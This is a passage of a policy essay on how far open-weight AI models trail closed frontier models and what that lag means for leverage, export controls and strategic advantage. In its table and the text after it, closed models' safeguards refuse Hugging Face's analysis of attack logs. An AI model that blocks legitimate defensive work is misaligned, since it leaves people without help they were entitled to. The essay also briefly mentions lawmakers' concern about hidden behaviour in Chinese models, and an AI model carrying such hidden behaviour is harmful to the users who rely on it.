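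Public measurements do not show open-weight models falling further behind over this period. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the frontier by almost seven months on the ECI when it was released in November 2025, and Kimi K3 trailed by just over four months at its release in July 2026. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 finds that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. So the followers seem to have accelerated too.

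Much of Anthropic's acceleration may also still be out of public view. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford argues that it shows only when unreleased models are included, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even after a release, the lag would be slow to reflect the acceleration, because it depends on when closed models passed the best open-weight model's level, not on how far they have gone since. The score gap and the catch-up time would change sooner.

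### What a lead of months could do

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research group Forethought, models what might happen once AI can do AI research on its own. Forethought gives about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress would then fit into one year, and about a 40 per cent chance that it would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20 per cent for one year and 10 per cent for four months.

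Mythos Preview came three years after GPT-4. If that much progress took only four months, and open-weight models were still four months behind at the end, the same lag as today, their users would be like someone with GPT-4 competing against someone with Mythos Preview.

These odds depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly returns to research diminish, which nobody has measured well. They also apply only once AI research is fully automated, a point Anthropic had not reached in August. But Mowshowitz notes that the doubled pace METR found came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapidly accelerating AI.

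In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led that project, argued that even fairly gradual progress could give one group such an advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate its rivals. Kokotajlo suggested that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough if AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast. Three years at ten times the old pace, or 0.3 years at a hundred times, equals about 30 years of ordinary progress, and Kokotajlo argued that a nation with a 30-year lead could historically dominate others.

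The argument assumes that the leader can keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo accepted that it fails if leaks become ten or more times as frequent. The lag then shrinks roughly as fast as progress speeds up, so the lead is worth no more than before.

SemiAnalysis expects competitors to keep copying the leaders' ideas, since "Nothing stays secret forever". They have managed to so far, partly through distillation. But keeping an idea secret for four months may be enough if the most important progress happens in that time. A developer that uses its strongest model only internally also gives competitors no answers from it to train on.

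Anthropic is keeping secret what drives the acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this information would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and called it commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Secrecy makes sense only if Anthropic thinks competitors could use the information, so his explanation supports both SemiAnalysis's view that ideas are easy to copy and Kokotajlo's view that leaders can hoard them.

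A leader would also need time to turn better AI into power outside AI. Cunningham and colleagues think progress may accelerate first in areas where computers can check the results, such as software and mathematics, while AI improves slowly at messier work. Local opposition, regulation and a lack of electricity can delay even a company with an excellent model. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition. If using a new capability requires two years of construction, a four-month lead will run out long before the work is done.

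This objection is weaker for anything a leader can do entirely by computer, such as trading, further AI research and finding software flaws, because these need no new factories. Slow deployment can also create a lasting advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that a country could win through infrastructure and widespread use even when frontier capabilities are converging. Access to the same models would not help a rival that couldn't use them on the same scale.

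The prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if the lead never materialised. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to America's early monopoly on nuclear weapons. If China expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months earlier, it might consider attacking American data centres. The comparison is also partly reassuring, because a larger American arsenal counted for much less once the Soviet Union could reliably retaliate. It is unknown whether AI has a similar threshold, beyond which a country with a weaker system could deter one with a stronger system.

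### If the leaders slow down

In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The strongest open-weight models come from other companies, so the effect on the lag would depend on whether those companies slowed too.

If the frontier moved at half its present speed and open-weight developers kept theirs, a four-month lag would disappear in eight months. In practice, open-weight developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they would have less to copy. If everyone halved their speed, the lag would grow to eight months, but the doubling time for task length would also rise from four months to eight. The leaders could still handle tasks twice as long, and defenders would have twice as much time to prepare.

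### The same weights, fewer copies

Even an open-weight model that matched the best closed one would not give everyone equal power, because those with more chips could run more copies and get more work done. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, counting only its most-used internal platform. A university with the same weights might be able to run a few dozen.

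Cunningham and colleagues model this by treating the number of copies of a model and their quality as partly interchangeable. On the estimates they cite, one extra ECI point has the same effect as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. An organisation running the same model as the leader with a tenth of the computing capacity would then be as badly off as if it had equal capacity but a model 8 to 15 points weaker. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, that equals a lag of roughly seven to thirteen months.

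The underlying estimates date from 2023. Even a thousand copies of a weak model may never solve a problem that one strong model can, though one copy of the weak model is enough for some tasks. A local newspaper checking a council's accounts may get everything it needs from open weights, but a group trying to match Anthropic's research would also need a similar supply of chips.

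## What the lag gives governments, and takes from them

A government can control who uses the best closed models if the companies that make them are on its territory. This power is less useful because anyone who loses access can still run an open-weight model that is some months behind. When the United States used the power in June 2026, American customers lost access along with foreign ones.

### The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag

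Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led the ECI in that period was American. The average is twice the 3.5-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models in October 2025, even though most leading open-weight models are now Chinese.

Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models in July 2024. That shortened the lag for open-weight models but not for Chinese models.

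The rules for what counts as a match probably matter more. The 3.5-month figure came from a method that counts statistical ties as matches, while Epoch AI's stricter rule gave an open-weight lag of six months for early 2026, close to the Chinese figure. The ends of the Chinese range fit two well-known cases: DeepSeek-R1, which came 4.3 months after o1-preview, and DeepSeek-V2, which came about 14 months after GPT-4.

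Since R1, Chinese open-weight models have mostly determined both the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag, but the two could diverge again. If Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max or a successor came close to the frontier, only the Chinese lag would shrink. A strong American open-weight model would shrink only the open-weight lag.

No American open-weight model is near that point yet. In early December, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that refuses to use Chinese models therefore has to fall back on an open-weight model six months behind the frontier instead of three.

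### What a threat to cut off access is worth

A state that hosts the leading developers can order them to stop serving a foreign company or country, and can ask for something in return for not doing so. The most it can ask for is roughly what the users would lose. They would fall back on the best model that the state can't take away, so

loss = net benefit of the closed model − net benefit of the fallback + cost of switching

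where the net benefit is what a model is worth to the user minus its price.

In the earlier example, an open-weight model costs $1 per task and fails one time in five, a closed model fails one time in ten, and each failure costs the buyer $20. With the open-weight model, a task costs $5 in total. If the closed model sells for $2 per task, the total is $4, so a buyer who loses access to it is $1 per task worse off. If the developer charges $3, which is all the model is worth to the buyer, the total is $5 with either model, and a buyer who loses access loses only the cost of switching. Higher prices therefore shift the benefit of a better model from buyers to its developer, which weakens a state's threat to cut those buyers off.

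The fallback also depends on how much the state cuts off. If an order covers one company's models, users can switch to another American developer. If it covers every American model, they need an open-weight model or a foreign closed one. Washington could also restrict chips, but those a country has already installed would keep working. The compressed file of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit in the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Any government can afford that many chips, though serving a whole civil service would take many more.

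### Who lost access in 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used this power to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

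According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the order followed a test in which Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, in a notice that Anthropic announced and Willison (2026) quotes. Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

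Anthropic made the only known concession, adding a safeguard that blocks some cybersecurity requests and sends them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The government cited national security and isn't known to have asked foreign customers or their governments for anything. The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens when people lose a model than of whether threatening to remove one works.

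Most users had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, and they still had good substitutes in Opus 4.8 and the rival GPT-5.5. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5 scored 60, GPT-5.5 scored 55, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model at the time of the order, scored 44. Anthropic also told customers it expected to restore access soon, so few had reason to rebuild their systems around another model.

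Chinese open-weight models gained users that summer, but the shift had begun before the suspension. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive". Nothing in these accounts links the increase to the suspension.

The effect on foreign governments may take longer to appear. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see Washington limit access have strong reasons to develop their own frontier models or find less restrictive partners. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), one expert expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. In Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), Dean Ball pointed out that the same administration wanted to export advanced chips to China while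 barring Britain from the best American models. If other countries prepare for the next order, it will hurt them less than the first one could have.

Two other cases show more about substitution, although no government ordered either of them.

| Case | Who decided | Who went without | Best substitute | Did they turn to open models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Anthropic | Everyone outside its programme of about 50, later 200, organisations | GPT-5.5; no open-weight match at building attacks until late August | Not known |
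| Fable 5, 12–30 June | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to everyone | All customers | Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 | No shift tied to the order |
| Help after the Hugging Face attack, July | Developers of closed models, through their safeguards | Hugging Face | GLM-5.2 | Yes |

When Hugging Face wanted to analyse the logs of the July attack, it first tried commercial closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This emergency switch by an American company to a Chinese model is the clearest example of a move to open weights.

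For almost five months, no open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at building attacks. If Washington had controlled access to both Mythos Preview and the similarly capable GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, a foreign government would have had no equally good alternative for that work. A government that controls access has the most leverage just after a jump in a capability that open-weight developers haven't yet reproduced, even if the average lag is short.

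A developer that controls a closed model also has some power over its own government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn reports that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and Anthropic is challenging this in court. An army that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need a developer's permission for each use. A short lag therefore makes it harder for developers to impose conditions on governments.

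### When a country's companies publish their weights

The Chinese government can't undo the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could stop Moonshot AI from publishing its next model. In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open-weight ones. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the talks had no timetable and might lead to nothing. According to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*, the Financial Times described possible export controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, but Reuters could not verify the report.

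Beijing seems to be considering a policy that the law firm Baker McKenzie calls "selective openness", under which China would keep publishing models that are good enough for most users and restrict the most advanced. Beijing did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model, in November.

A halt to publication would take effect slowly. Fable 5's customers lost the model in one evening, but a bank that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro would lose nothing on the first day. After half a year, today's three-month lag on the Progress Index would have grown to nine months if nobody else had published a better model.

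Without Chinese open-weight models, users would fall about three months further behind if American ones kept arriving about three months after Chinese models of the same quality would have. But American companies publish when it suits them, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that this leaves users unable to plan around future releases. The think tank proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, in exchange for publishing capable models on a predictable schedule after independent risk tests.

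The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China also raised concerns about dependence on China in a report published on 20 November. The report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They warn that replacing a model can take months.

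The committees studied three American companies. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. This suggests they would switch if something better came along. Switching would be harder for a company that has built its own product on one model than for a company that only sends it requests.

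The Huawei comparison is also weaker for models that companies run themselves. Huawei's customers needed it for spare parts and updates, but a copy of Kimi K2.5 works without Moonshot AI. The committees also worry about hidden behaviour in Chinese models. Uren finds this part of their case vague, because any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect, and companies should prepare for them whoever made the model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' output as untrusted.

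### Washington's dispute after Kimi K3

Before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, US officials had tried to restrict Chinese models, but colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped them. By 20 July, four days after the announcement, support for a ban was growing again. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) also reported that officials could use softer methods, such as procurement rules and public pressure on American companies. Ball described a similar approach, and Sacks attacked it.

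The threats soon became public. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Lawfare reports. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

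The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Adding Moonshot AI would probably restrict the company's access to American suppliers more than Americans' access to Kimi. The House report notes that Z.ai is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used the company's model in July and Americans can still download the weights. This casts doubt on the claim in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that listing a Chinese developer would effectively cut off US access to its models.

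On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter supporting open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash but not Anthropic.

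The letter's signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and warned against "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter did not mention China, so a company could sign it and still support limits on Chinese models. This may have made it easier for OpenAI to sign.

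On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies its voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework applies only to closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This leaves out American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, though The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* presented it as an exemption for Chinese developers. Officials told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The White House didn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily check whether open-weight models have since been added.

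The exclusion made little difference to what the government could learn about Chinese models. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before the weights came out, and CAISI could test any published model without its developer's help. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials were separately negotiating possible limits on the use of Chinese models.

Congress has also considered how to help American alternatives. Under the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models and publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries. It would also assess the foreign models' risks, including censorship and help with weapons. Gabe Evans, the Republican who introduced the bill, does not mention banning them. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe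 Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). As of early December, no further action was known. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The two Republican chairmen behind the November House report want to go further by banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, but the chairmen want a general ban. They will lose control of their committees in January because Democrats won both houses in November.

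Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that late November's talks on the year-end defence bill were about chip exports to China. On 23 November, the Commerce Department also added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, but no Chinese model developer. Together with the new rule on rented chips, this suggests that Washington had found it easier to limit what Chinese developers can train than what Americans can download.

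### Options for a country without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company at the frontier, so they can't withhold a leading model from anyone. Their bargaining position depends on how far behind they would be if they lost access to closed models. The table is based on the current rate of progress, with the length of task that AI can complete doubling about every four months.

| Lag of the fallback | How much longer the frontier's tasks are | A current example |
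|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | Ergo in December 2026 |
| 12 months | 8 times | Kimi K3.1 Pro in September 2027, if nobody publishes a better model |

If open-weight models trail the frontier by three months, a country can refuse most of Washington's demands, even at the risk of losing access to frontier models. Its tax office could keep sorting letters and its programmers could keep most of their tools, provided the country had downloaded and tested the weights before the dispute began and had enough chips to run them. Washington would then have more leverage through the country's next order of chips than through its access to models.

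A six-month lag would still be tolerable for routine work, but researchers and companies that compete with users of the best models would notice it. The country would have more reason to pay for contracts with several closed developers, but if they were all American, a single US government order could cut off access to all of them. At present, a country can fall back on open models three months behind the frontier only if it accepts Chinese ones, so American pressure on allies to avoid Chinese models also makes those allies more dependent on American closed models.

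With a 12-month lag, a threat to cut off access becomes serious. The country might accept conditions on how it uses American models, or join others to fund a developer of their own. In the earlier compute example, having a tenth of the compute meant a lag of about a year, so such a project would be a poor substitute for open-weight models that are three or six months behind. It would be more useful as insurance in case Chinese and American companies stop publishing their best weights.

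For security, only countries with access to the closed models can use the lag to prepare. Elsewhere, defenders and attackers get the open-weight model on the same day.

In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool with an open-weight DeepSeek model. A country facing such attacks might gain more from guaranteed early access to closed models for its banks and hospitals than from cheaper closed models for everyone else.
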